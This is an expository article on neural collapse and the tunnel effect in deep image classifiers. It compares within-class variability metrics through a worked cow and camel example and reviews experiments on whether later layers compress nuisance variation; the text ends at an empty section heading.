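# Neural Collapse, the Tunnel Effect and Whether Depth Makes Learned Features Invariant

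## What collapse, tunnel and invariance mean, and how they are measured

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of deep neural networks that classify inputs. The vectors the network computes for inputs of the same class gather around a single point, and the points for the different classes spread out symmetrically. The tunnel effect is a related pattern across the depth of a network, in which the early layers make the classes easy to tell apart and the later layers mostly compress the result. Both patterns bear on an old hope that a network with enough layers learns to disregard whatever does not matter to its task, such as the lighting in a photograph or the scenery behind an object. Whether they support that hope depends largely on what "disregard" means and how it is measured.

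### A classifier in two parts

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels in photographs, where some of the animals stand on grass and some on sand. The network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020), which named neural collapse, divides such a network into two parts. All the layers but the last form an encoder h, which turns an image x into a feature vector h(x) of p numbers. The last layer is a linear readout, with a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c for each of the C classes. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and adds the constant to get the score ⟨w_c, h(x)⟩ + b_c, then outputs the class with the highest score.

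The readout's answer depends only on the differences between class scores. C classes have only C − 1 independent differences, so at most C − 1 directions in feature space can affect the answer. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, trained some networks with 256 features and ten classes. In a network of that shape, at least 247 of the 256 directions cannot affect the answer, and the encoder can represent anything in them, including a full description of the background.

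### Three ways to ignore a background

In this example the background is a nuisance variable. The usual formal definition comes from *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), which defines a nuisance for a task as a random variable that affects the data but is statistically independent of the answer. What counts as a nuisance therefore depends on the task. If the task were to tell whether the photographer was in a desert, the sand would indicate the answer and the animal's species would be the nuisance.

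The formal definition counts a variable as a nuisance only if it is independent of the label. This excludes the background when most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand, because the background then predicts the label. But an animal classifier still should not rely on the background, so it is more useful to define a nuisance variable as any property of the input that should not affect the answer to the stated task. A nuisance variable that predicts the label in the training data is called a spurious feature.

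Someone who claims that a network ignores the background may then mean any of these:

- Representational invariance: the feature vector h(x) does not change when the same cow moves from grass to sand.
- Functional invariance: the output does not change when the cow moves, whatever the features do.
- No information: nobody could recover the background from h(x), even with a very powerful decoder.

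Representational invariance guarantees functional invariance, because the readout depends only on the features. The converse is false, because the features can change in a direction the readout ignores. Representational invariance also doesn't imply that the features carry no information about the background. If cows tend to appear on grass, an encoder that responds only to the animal is representationally invariant, yet its features predict the background better than chance. It is unusual but possible for a feature to change with the background and, on its own, carry no information about it. This happens if the feature flips whenever the background changes and also flips with an unrelated property that half of all images have.

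The literature uses "invariant" for all of this. The 2017 paper calls features invariant when they are statistically independent of the nuisance. A special case is h(g·x) = h(x) for every transformation g, such as a rotation. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022), motivated by how often people call a model "invariant" to some transformation, introduces metrics that measure invariance separately from loss and accuracy. Separate metrics are needed because a network can classify well even if its features change a great deal when the background changes.

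The most direct way to measure invariance is to alter the nuisance in an image and measure how far the network's response moves. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares that movement with the movement under a generic change of the same size. The measure tests functional invariance when applied to the output and representational invariance when applied to internal activations. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) uses the variance of each layer's activations, mainly under rotations, scalings and translations. All such measures require naming the nuisance in advance and having a way to change it. Measures of collapse require only class labels, so they are easy to apply to any classifier, but they show only how much the features of a class vary, not what the variation reflects.

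### The four parts of neural collapse

Write μ_c for the mean feature vector of class c over the training images, and μ_G for the mean of all of them. Two covariance matrices then describe the cloud of features:

Σ_W = average over all training images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how far, and in which directions, images differ from the mean of their own class. The between-class covariance Σ_B measures how far apart the class means are. When every class has the same number of images, the two add up to the total covariance Σ_T.

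Papyan and colleagues describe four tendencies that appear as training continues after the network stops making errors on its training images.

- NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0. Every feature vector moves to the mean of its class, so that all the cows land on one point and all the camels on another.
- NC2, symmetric means: the vectors μ_c − μ_G approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1). This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame: two opposite points for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three, a regular tetrahedron for four.
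- NC3, self-duality: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, where the rows of W are the readout's weight vectors and the columns of M are the centred class means. Up to a common scale, each weight vector comes to coincide with the mean of its class.
- NC4, nearest class centre: the class with the highest score, arg max_c (⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c), comes to agree with the class whose mean is closest, arg min_c ‖h − μ_c‖.

In the review *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) measures each of the four properties with a number and considers a network collapsed when all four tend to zero. The number for NC4 is the share of training images on which the readout and the nearest-mean rule disagree. NC1 is the property that concerns nuisance variables such as background, because their effects on the features appear as variation within a class.

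### Numbers for compression

Σ_W on its own is a poor yardstick. Divide every feature by ten and Σ_W shrinks a hundredfold, while a readout with weights ten times as large gives exactly the same answers. The spread within classes needs a comparison with the distance between them, and the usual one, which also goes by the name NC1, is

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Papyan and colleagues read the trace as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, with the spread within classes as the noise and the separation of the means as the signal. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) relates it to Fisher's ratio, a much older statistic. It remains in current use, for example in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026).

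The dagger in Σ_B† denotes the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. Σ_B has no ordinary inverse when there are more than C − 1 features, because the C centred class means add up to zero and so span at most C − 1 directions. The pseudo-inverse inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and returns zero in all the others.

Galanti and colleagues prefer a measure that takes two classes at a time, the class-distance-normalized variance:

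CDNV = (Var_i + Var_j) / (2‖μ_i − μ_j‖²)

Var_i is the mean squared distance of the features of class i from their own mean, over all p directions. Averaging the measure over all pairs of classes gives one figure for the network. The measure was chosen because it simplifies the proofs, and *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) recommends it because it takes little compute.

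Neural collapse originally described the last layer of features. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) applies the NC1 formula to each layer, but work on the tunnel effect mostly relies on two other tools. One is the linear probe, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which measures the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the features of a single layer while the network stays frozen. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) probe every layer and define the start of the tunnel as the layer where the probe reaches 95% (or, more strictly, 98%) of the network's final accuracy. The layers up to that point are the extractor. In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) define a similar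 boundary without training a probe. Their "effective depth" is the first layer at which the nearest-mean rule correctly classifies nearly all the training images.

Researchers can also probe for the nuisance. If a linear classifier trained on the frozen features can tell grass from sand, the features contain that information. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a non-linear decoder might still recover it.

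The other tool is numerical rank. Masarczyk and colleagues compute the singular values of a layer's covariance matrix, which are the variances of the features along their principal directions, and count those above one thousandth of the largest. Because standard deviation is the square root of variance, a direction drops out of the count once its standard deviation falls below about 3% of the largest. A probe may still read such a direction easily, so a fall in numerical rank shows that directions have become relatively narrow but doesn't show that they are gone.

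### One set of features, two verdicts

Suppose an encoder produces two features. Photographs of cows have mean features (1, 0), and photographs of camels have mean features (−1, 0). The vertical coordinate records the background, with +2 for grass and −2 for sand. Half of the photographs in each class show grass and half show sand, so the vertical variance within each class is 4. The horizontal variance within each class is 0.01, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each class.

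The overall mean is (0, 0), so Σ_B is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, and its pseudo-inverse is the same matrix. Σ_W has 0.01 and 4 on its diagonal. The diagonal entries of Σ_W Σ_B† are therefore 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and 4 × 0 = 0. The trace is 0.01, and dividing it by the number of classes, 2, gives NC1 = 0.005.

Each class has a total variance of 0.01 + 4 = 4.01, and the squared distance between the means is 4, so the CDNV is (4.01 + 4.01)/(2 × 4) = 1.0025.

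So these features have almost completely collapsed as measured by NC1, but not at all as measured by CDNV, since the variance within a class is as large as the squared distance between the classes. The NC1 metric is low even though the NC1 property, which requires Σ_W to approach zero, does not hold, because Σ_W is far from zero here.

Neither formula contains a mistake. The nearest-mean rule compares the squared distance to the camel mean with the squared distance to the cow mean, and the difference between them is

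(h₁ + 1)² + h₂² − (h₁ − 1)² − h₂² = 4h₁

The vertical coordinate cancels, so a cow on sand is still classified as a cow and functional invariance holds. Representational invariance fails, because moving the cow from grass to sand shifts its features by 4, twice the distance between the average cow and the average camel. The claim that the features contain no information about the background also fails, because the sign of the vertical coordinate always identifies the background. Relabelling the same photographs by background gives class means of (0, 2) and (0, −2), an NC1 of exactly 0 and a CDNV of about 0.063. By either measure, the encoder's features are more collapsed for backgrounds than for animals.

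Other papers propose measures that resolve the disagreement in favor of one side. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) argues that CDNV counts variance that can never change a classification decision. Its directional CDNV divides only the variance along the line between two class means by the squared distance between them. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (Xu and Liu, 2023) proposes the Variability Collapse Index, 1 − tr(Σ_T† Σ_B)/rank(Σ_B). The index is designed to stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features, because the best achievable loss of a linear probe does too.

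| Measure | Value in the example | Value at full collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Directional CDNV | 0.0025 | 0 |
| NC1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Variability Collapse Index | 0.0099 | 0 |
| CDNV | 1.0025 | 0 |
| Numerical rank | 2 | 1 |

Papers also define these measures differently. Galanti and colleagues omit the division by C from the NC1 trace, which would give 0.01 here, and Luthra and colleagues omit the 2 from the denominator of CDNV, which would give 2.005. Readers can compare figures from different papers only after checking the formulas.

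Galanti and colleagues computed both kinds of measure for their own networks, trained on small images, and reported that the two behave in essentially the same way. Xu and Liu give a reason not to assume that this holds for other networks. They trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, on the thousand classes of ImageNet and split the within-class variance into a part inside the span of the class means and a part outside it. The inside part fell steadily during training while the outside part kept growing. This shows that spread can shrink in the directions NC1 measures and grow in others. It does not show that CDNV rose, because by their formula these are raw variances, and the class means may have moved apart at the same time. They also prove that, unless the usual training loss is modified to penalise large features, any amount of within-class variance can be added in directions orthogonal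 to the readout's weights without changing the loss.

NC1 also has a practical weakness. It can be large or small for the same features, depending on the cutoff below which the software treats an eigenvalue of Σ_B as zero. In the same ResNet50, the 999th eigenvalue was about 0.002, so a pseudo-inverse that keeps this direction multiplies the within-class variance along it by about 500.

*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) uses another measure, effective rank, which is a smoothed count of the directions in which features spread. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, it reports a within-class effective rank of 22.5 on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, and 96.4 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. It concludes that such training fails to reach neural collapse. But effective rank, as usually defined, depends on how evenly features spread across directions,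 not on how far they spread, so it can be high even when the features of a class are tightly packed. These networks could therefore still have a very small NC1.

There are three competing interpretations of these patterns. The first is that depth makes a network ignore irrelevant variation. The second is that the compression depends on the data and the training set-up. The third is that within-class information does not disappear, but either becomes small or stays because the task needs it. These interpretations differ on four questions: whether compression erases information or only shrinks it, whether it extends to inputs the network was not trained on, whether it occurs in tasks other than classification, and whether it removes the right variation.

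## Why trained classifiers pull each class towards one point

The best support for the claim that depth teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation is how regularly collapse appears. Papyan and colleagues trained three types of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets, ranging in difficulty from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet. For each of the 21 combinations, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates, training 480 networks in all, and kept the network with the lowest test error at the end of training. Every class had the same number of images. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or flipping training images. They trained each network to minimise cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets.

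Much of this training took place after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Cross-entropy also depends on how confident a network is in the right label, so it stays above zero even when every training image is classified correctly, and gradient descent keeps changing the weights. The paper calls this stretch the terminal phase of training. It dates the start from 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, rather than 100%, because several of the datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit.

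As training went on, the networks moved towards all four properties of neural collapse. NC1 kept falling well into the terminal phase, when the networks already classified every training image correctly. Tighter classes weren't needed to get those images right, so something else in the training must have caused the tightening.

### How much spread remains

Papyan and colleagues plot NC1 on a logarithmic scale and describe the remaining variation as negligible. But in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the first row of the same plot, which covers one of the three architectures, to put the final value at about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST and above 1 on ImageNet.

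NC1 compares variances, so at 10⁻⁴ the features of a class spread about 1% as widely as the class means do, while at 1 they spread just as widely. The ImageNet value may be inflated, though, because directions in which the class means barely differ can raise NC1, as in Xu and Liu's ResNet50.

A simpler ratio avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues divide the spread of each class by the length of its mean vector, then average over classes. They get about 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST and cite about 0.33 for ImageNet from Cui and colleagues (2024), which is more than 400 times as large. Their own method presupposes incomplete collapse, because it adjusts for how widely each class spreads, but the gap is too large for this assumption to matter much.

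They attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task and to the modern habits of early stopping and data augmentation. Those habits cannot explain the original ImageNet result, because those networks were trained for 300 passes without augmentation. The networks were also trained on only 600 images per class, about half of the full dataset, which should have made the training images easier to fit. That leaves the difficulty of the task, or perhaps a terminal phase that was still too short.

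*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* concludes that inspection of feature layers does not support the idea that each class shrinks to a single point. This is hard to dispute if "point" is meant literally, since Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023) observe in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* that the measures of collapse level off above zero in every empirical paper on the subject. The evidence supports a regular tendency towards collapse, but on hard datasets the classes can remain far from it.

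### Why free features land on one point

The usual explanation of this tendency is the unconstrained features model. It removes the encoder, so the feature vector of each training image is optimised directly, along with the readout. Zhu, Ding and colleagues justify this simplification in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) by noting that modern networks often have enough parameters to learn almost any representation of their training data.

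The mathematics is easiest with squared error in place of cross-entropy. For C classes with N images each, Tirer and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

(1/2CN) Σ ‖W h_i − y_i‖² + (λ_H/2CN) Σ ‖h_i‖² + (λ_W/2C) ‖W‖²

The sums run over all the training images. The target y_i is a list of C numbers, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term measures error, and the other two penalise large features (with strength λ_H) and large readout weights (with strength λ_W).

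Now hold the readout W fixed. Each feature vector appears only in its own error and its own penalty, so the problem splits into a separate one for every image:

minimise ‖W h − y_c‖² + λ_H ‖h‖²

The image itself appears nowhere in this expression, only its class c, so the problem is the same for every cow. The error term is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl, possibly with some flat directions. The penalty curves upwards in every direction. Their sum is therefore strictly convex and has exactly one minimum:

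h = (WᵀW + λ_H I)⁻¹ w_c

The features of every cow example must equal this point. The argument holds for any readout, including the best one, so the optimal solution has exactly zero within-class variability. It also applies to cross-entropy, which is convex in the features too, although the minimum has no such simple formula.

The earlier example of cows and camels makes the role of the penalty visible. There the horizontal feature h₁ separated the animals and the vertical feature h₂ recorded the background. Suppose the readout has weights (1, 0) for cow and (−1, 0) for camel, and λ_H = 0.1. The problem for each photograph of a cow is to minimise

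(h₁ − 1)² + h₁² + 0.1(h₁² + h₂²)

The minimum is at h₁ ≈ 0.48 and h₂ = 0, so the background has vanished from the features. It vanished because any non-zero h₂ adds to the penalty on size, not because it interfered with telling cows from camels. The readout does not use h₂, so changing h₂ does not change the error. With λ_H = 0, the background could stay at any strength. Even with the penalty, the pull on h₂ is weak, because the penalised loss is 21 times less curved along h₂ than along h₁.

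In practice, training usually limits the features only indirectly, by penalising the encoder's weights. According to *Neural Collapse by Design*, if weight decay applies only to the readout, the network can shrink the readout's weights and enlarge the features by the same factor, which reduces the penalty without changing the scores. The loss can then approach zero without collapse.

### Why the class means spread out evenly

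The argument so far gives each class a single point but does not determine how the points are arranged. Papyan and colleagues treat the arrangement as a problem of communication over a noisy channel. A sender transmits one of C points, each at most distance 1 from the origin. The channel adds random noise, and a linear classifier has to identify which point the sender chose. When the noise is very small, almost all errors come from confusing the two closest points, so the best arrangement makes the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible.

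A short calculation shows which arrangement that is. Summed over all pairs of classes, the squared distances satisfy

Σ ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖² = C Σ ‖μ_c‖² − ‖Σ μ_c‖² ≤ C²

There are C(C − 1)/2 pairs of points, so the average squared distance is at most 2C/(C − 1), and the smallest squared distance cannot exceed that limit either. The smallest reaches the limit only when all pairs are equally far apart, every point has length 1 and the points add up to zero, which is the simplex arrangement of NC2. Papyan and colleagues also prove that, once the features have collapsed and the means form a simplex, the best readout aligns with the means and agrees with the nearest-mean rule.

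Their derivation of the simplex assumes small within-class spread. In the unconstrained features model, both the simplex and the small spread follow from the loss. Zhu, Ding and colleagues prove that for cross-entropy with weight decay on the features and the readout, the collapsed simplex solutions are the only global minima. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a strict saddle, where the loss decreases in some direction. An optimiser that can escape saddles will therefore reach collapse from any starting point. This is stronger than showing that collapse is optimal, since training might never reach an optimal solution.

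They also fixed the readout of a ResNet18 as a simplex from the start, with only as many features as classes, and trained only the encoder. This cut memory use by more than 20% with no loss of test performance, so learning the readout was unnecessary, at least for that network.

### What the model leaves out

The input plays no part in this explanation. If someone shuffled the labels at random, so that half of the cows were labelled as camels, the unconstrained features model would predict the same collapse, with cows and camels mixed together at each point. The model therefore gives no reason to think that an encoder removes variation because the variation is irrelevant. The collapse it predicts removes every difference between images with the same label, including differences that a person would consider important. The model also makes no prediction for new images, because it assigns feature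 vectors only to the training set.

A real encoder also produces all its features with one shared set of weights, so adjusting the weights to move one cow image's features towards the class mean moves the features of other images too. The features of two photographs that look very different may be hard to bring together. *CÆNL (2026)* notes that the model leaves out the learning dynamics of a finite network. It also cites work by Súkeník and colleagues showing that, in deeper versions of the model, lower-rank solutions sometimes do better than the symmetric pattern of full collapse.

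Other theorists have narrowed the gap between the model and real networks. *Neural Collapse Dynamics (2026)* lists end-to-end results for wide networks and proofs that collapse is optimal in ResNets and in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It adds that all this work concerns the collapsed state, and that what triggers collapse has remained poorly understood.

### Features tied to an earlier layer

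Tirer and colleagues bring back some of what the unconstrained model discards. They give each image a second feature vector, h_i⁰, which represents its features at an earlier layer, and add a penalty for moving away from it:

(β/2CN) Σ ‖h_i − h_i⁰‖²

A large β means that the layers in between can change the features only a little. With the readout fixed, the best feature vector becomes

h_i = (WᵀW + (λ_H + β) I)⁻¹ (w_c + β h_i⁰)

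which depends on the image through h_i⁰. If the features of two cows differ by δ at the earlier layer, they differ by β(WᵀW + (λ_H + β) I)⁻¹ δ afterwards. The new difference is smaller than δ but never zero.

The full analysis also lets the readout adjust, and it starts from features that have almost collapsed. Each step then shrinks small deviations from collapse only slightly. The strongest reduction applies to differences within a class that change the class scores, and it multiplies them by about 1 − √(λ_H/λ_W)/β. With β = 100 and both penalties at 0.01, this factor is 0.99, so one step removes about 1% of the deviation. For differences that the readout ignores, the formula above gives a factor of β/(β + λ_H), which is 0.9999 with the same values, so one step removes about 0.01%.

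NC1 plausibly levels off above zero because the last layers receive features with some spread left in them and can remove only part of it. The analysis also explains why, in experiments, NC1 usually ends closer to zero than the measure of symmetry among the class means. A few kinds of deviation pass through unreduced, but they do not add to the spread within a class, so they hinder the convergence of the means without affecting NC1.

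If the readout already ignores a nuisance variable such as the background, the last layers have very little effect on it. They mostly compress variation that could have changed the answer. Xu and Liu's ResNet50 fits this ordering, but its variance outside the span of the class means grew, whereas the theoretical model predicts a slow decline.

Tirer and colleagues have a second result that does not require near-collapse. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps and a readout that is always optimal for the current features, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between class means falls steadily to zero. Unlike NC1, this ratio includes variance in every direction, so it would reflect the background in the cow example. This decrease implies that when β is large enough, later features have a lower ratio than earlier ones, which matches the gradual collapse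 across layers already found in experiments.

Their theory implies that the penalty on features matters more for collapse than the penalty on the readout. To test this, they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and either doubled or removed weight decay, separately for the encoder and the last layer. Changing the encoder's weight decay had the larger effect, with both squared error and cross-entropy. Doubling it brought the network closer to collapse, and removing it left the network further away. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the original observations, because the experiment changed the supposed cause. But it covers only one architecture and one dataset. With cross-entropy, a stronger penalty on the last layer also sometimes brought the network closer to collapse, more than the near-collapse theory would suggest. Optimiser and temperature also affect how far collapse goes.

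### The claims about accuracy and robustness

Papyan and colleagues claim that collapse has practical benefits. Between the point of zero training error and the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, two of which were on ImageNet, where the DenseNet dropped from 65.04% to 62.38%. These figures probably look better than they should, because the researchers kept the learning rate with the best test error in the last epoch, which favours networks that happened to finish well.

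To measure robustness, they searched for the smallest change to each of 100 test images per combination that would alter the predicted class. The size of this change, relative to the size of the image, grew by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 after training error reached zero. The mean is about ten times the median, which suggests that a few combinations account for most of the gain. They had theoretical reasons to expect some improvement, because a readout with simplex geometry does not amplify noise more in some directions than in others. But this applies to noise in the features, and the encoder can amplify a small change to the pixels.

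Both benefits appeared while the features were collapsing, but collapse may not have caused them, because longer training also changes much else in a network. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning (2022)* reports several settings in which more collapse on the training set goes with worse test performance.

The NC1 measurements come entirely from training images. Papyan and colleagues used test images to compare the readout with the nearest-mean rule, but the two rules can agree on an image whose features lie far from every class mean, so their agreement doesn't show that test features collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* found that the features of test images did not collapse in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

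## What the extra layers of a deep classifier do

The original description of neural collapse concerns the features at the end of an encoder, so it leaves open whether the last layer alone gathers each class together or many layers contribute. If depth produces invariance as its proponents hope, adding layers to a network that already classifies well should compress the features and do little else.

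### Collapse before the last layer

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for all four properties of neural collapse at every layer. They trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain stacks of fully connected layers), convolutional networks and ResNets on four datasets of small images. For each layer they computed the share of the total variance that lies within classes:

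tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_T)

They call a layer collapsed when this share is below about 0.2. Unlike NC1, the share includes variance in every direction of feature space. The encoder in the cow and camel example had an NC1 of only 0.005. But its within-class variance was 4.01 and its between-class variance was 1, so its share was 4.01/5.01, or 0.80.

In the trained networks, the share fell with depth and stayed below the threshold after a certain layer. In those later layers, the nearest-mean rule also agreed with the network's predictions, and the class means approached the simplex arrangement, most closely near the output. Collapse therefore also occurs before the last layer. The threshold is lenient, though, because at a share of 0.2 the features of a class still spread half as widely as the class means do. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* reports a related pattern before the last layer in networks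 that predict numbers instead of classes.

If extra layers only compress, the classes should separate at the same layer however deep the network is. Galanti and colleagues, who introduced effective depth, trained convolutional networks of many depths on CIFAR-10. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, the nearest-mean rule correctly classified about 100% of the training images from the eighth layer onwards.

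When they replaced 2% of the MNIST training labels with random ones, the effective depth of a ten-layer network rose from 5 to 10. With or without the random labels, the last layer separated the classes perfectly, much as the unconstrained features model would predict. Early separation seems to require labels that reflect something the images of a class have in common, so it is better evidence for the invariance reading than collapse at the last layer.

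However, it is evidence about separation, not compression, because the cow and camel features satisfied the nearest-mean rule even though the background signal in them had not been reduced.

### The tunnel experiments

Masarczyk and colleagues generalized the idea into a hypothesis that the layers of large networks split into an extractor and a tunnel, and that the tunnel makes the features less useful for out-of-distribution data. They trained MLPs, VGGs and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a ten-class dataset that combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet images. They also trained a linear probe at every layer. The table gives the layer at which the probe reached 95% and 98% of the network's final accuracy.

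| Network | Dataset | 95% reached at layer | 98% reached at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The number in a network's name is its number of layers, so VGG-19 has 12 layers left after its probe reaches 95% on CIFAR-10. The result for ResNet-34 on the same dataset is less clear, because it has 14 layers left at the 95% threshold but only 5 at 98%. Even at a fixed threshold, the paper's figures for the same network and dataset differ by one or two layers between experiments, so the boundary is approximate.

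The thresholds also make the tunnel's contribution look smaller than it may be. Suppose a network ends with 90% accuracy. A layer at 95% of that figure has 85.5% accuracy and a 14.5% error rate. The remaining layers cut the error rate to 10%, removing almost a third of the mistakes. At the 98% threshold, they would still remove about 15%. These layers do mostly compress, but their effect on accuracy still matters to a user who cares about errors.

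The clearest support for the hypothesis comes from varying the depth. Masarczyk and colleagues trained MLPs with 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers on CIFAR-10, and the tunnel began at the fourth layer in all of them. In both VGG-16 and VGG-19, it began at layer 7. The added layers lengthened the tunnel without changing the extractor. Galanti and colleagues had found much the same using a different measure and training images.

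Width had a less consistent effect. Cutting VGG-19 to a quarter of its width moved the start of the tunnel from layer 7 to layer 8, and doubling the width left it at 7. In ResNet-34, either change moved it from layer 20 to layer 24. The number of classes sometimes had a larger effect. ResNet-34's tunnel began at layer 9 with three of CINIC-10's classes and at layer 17 with all ten. An easier task therefore seems to need fewer layers, and the remaining layers form the tunnel.

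In a study of networks that learn several tasks in turn, Masarczyk and colleagues also trained shortened versions of VGG-19 from scratch on tasks made of five CIFAR-10 classes. These performed about as well as the full network unless they were shorter than its extractor, so a designer could leave out the tunnel for this kind of task.

### Low rank from the start, and layers that still matter

In the tunnel of VGG-19, the numerical rank of the features falls to roughly the number of classes. The features of each class draw together, and the class means move apart. This resembles neural collapse but begins much earlier in training. The rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 steps and stayed there until the end.

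With 128 images per step, 75 steps cover 9,600 images, less than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set. The network can't have learned much by then about which details of an image are irrelevant. Neural collapse, by contrast, continues long after the network stops making errors on its training images. A low rank at step 75 may not mean that anything has shrunk, because numerical rank also falls when a few directions grow quickly.

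In ResNets, the rank stayed higher than in VGGs and jumped at layer 29 of ResNet-34, at the end of the second-to-last stage. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed the skip connections, which carry features past a pair of layers unchanged, the jump disappeared and the tunnel began two layers earlier.

During training, the weights in the tunnel changed much less than those in the extractor, but these small changes mattered. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network's performance dropped significantly, even though a linear probe at the tunnel's entrance can do almost as well as the whole network.

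Rangamani and colleagues obtained what looks like the opposite result. In ten-layer MLPs, they fixed the weights of some upper layers in a simplex pattern and trained only the layers below. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, but fixing layers further down did.

Timing probably explains the difference. When the upper layers are fixed before training, the lower layers can adapt to them. When the tunnel is reset after training, the readout receives features it was not fitted to, and no further training corrects the mismatch. This explanation is not certain, because the two experiments also used different networks and datasets. It is consistent with the result that shortened networks can be trained without a tunnel, even though a trained tunnel cannot be replaced with a random one.

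### Whether compression comes early or late

The tunnel results place strong compression in the later layers, but Parker and colleagues conclude in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* that almost all of the reduction in within-class variance happens in the shallower layers. They trained an MLP with six hidden layers, a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on five datasets and computed NC1 at each layer on the training images. In most cases NC1 fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept approaching the simplex arrangement through all the layers. CIFAR-100 was an exception, with noisy values and no significant fall in NC1 over training.

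Part of the conflict may come from what counts as a deep layer. Parker and colleagues measured the eight convolutional layers of VGG11. If the extractor takes up about seven layers of a VGG regardless of its total depth, they had hardly any tunnel to observe. In the MLPs that Masarczyk and colleagues trained, the tunnel began at layer 4, so only the last few layers of a six-layer network would be in the tunnel.

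The measures also differ. Masarczyk and colleagues report raw within-class variance, whereas NC1 measures it relative to between-class variance. But this difference alone cannot resolve the conflict. In the VGG-19 tunnel, the class means moved apart while within-class variance fell, so the ratio of total within-class to total between-class variance would fall even faster than the raw variance.

The direction of the variance is a better candidate explanation, because NC1 measures variance only in the directions in which the class means differ. In the cow and camel example, suppose one more layer halves the background coordinate, from ±2 to ±1, and leaves the other coordinate unchanged. The raw within-class variance drops from 4.01 to 1.01, and CDNV drops from 1.0025 to about 0.25, but NC1 stays at 0.005. A network that removed variance in the directions separating the class means early, and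 other variance late, would therefore produce both sets of results.

The near-collapse analysis by Tirer and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to doubt this account. In their analysis, a layer has the strongest effect on differences that change the class scores and almost none on differences that the readout ignores. A tunnel that mainly compresses directions outside the span of the class means would do the opposite. However, their analysis starts from features that have almost collapsed, and features at the entrance of a tunnel may be far from collapse.

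A third possibility is that "almost all of the reduction" refers to absolute amounts. If each of ten layers halved NC1, the first three would account for about 88% of the total fall, even though every layer reduced NC1 by the same proportion. Earlier experiments cited by Súkeník and colleagues found that NC1 falls log-linearly with depth, meaning by a roughly constant factor per layer. Such a fall is a straight line with no plateau on a logarithmic scale, so this would explain the result only if the plateau appears on a linear scale.

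To decide between these explanations, someone would have to compute NC1, total within-class variance and rank on the same deep networks. The existing results consistently show that within-class variance is lower in the late layers than in the early ones, but they don't establish that most of the decrease happens in the tunnel.

### Why many layers favour few directions

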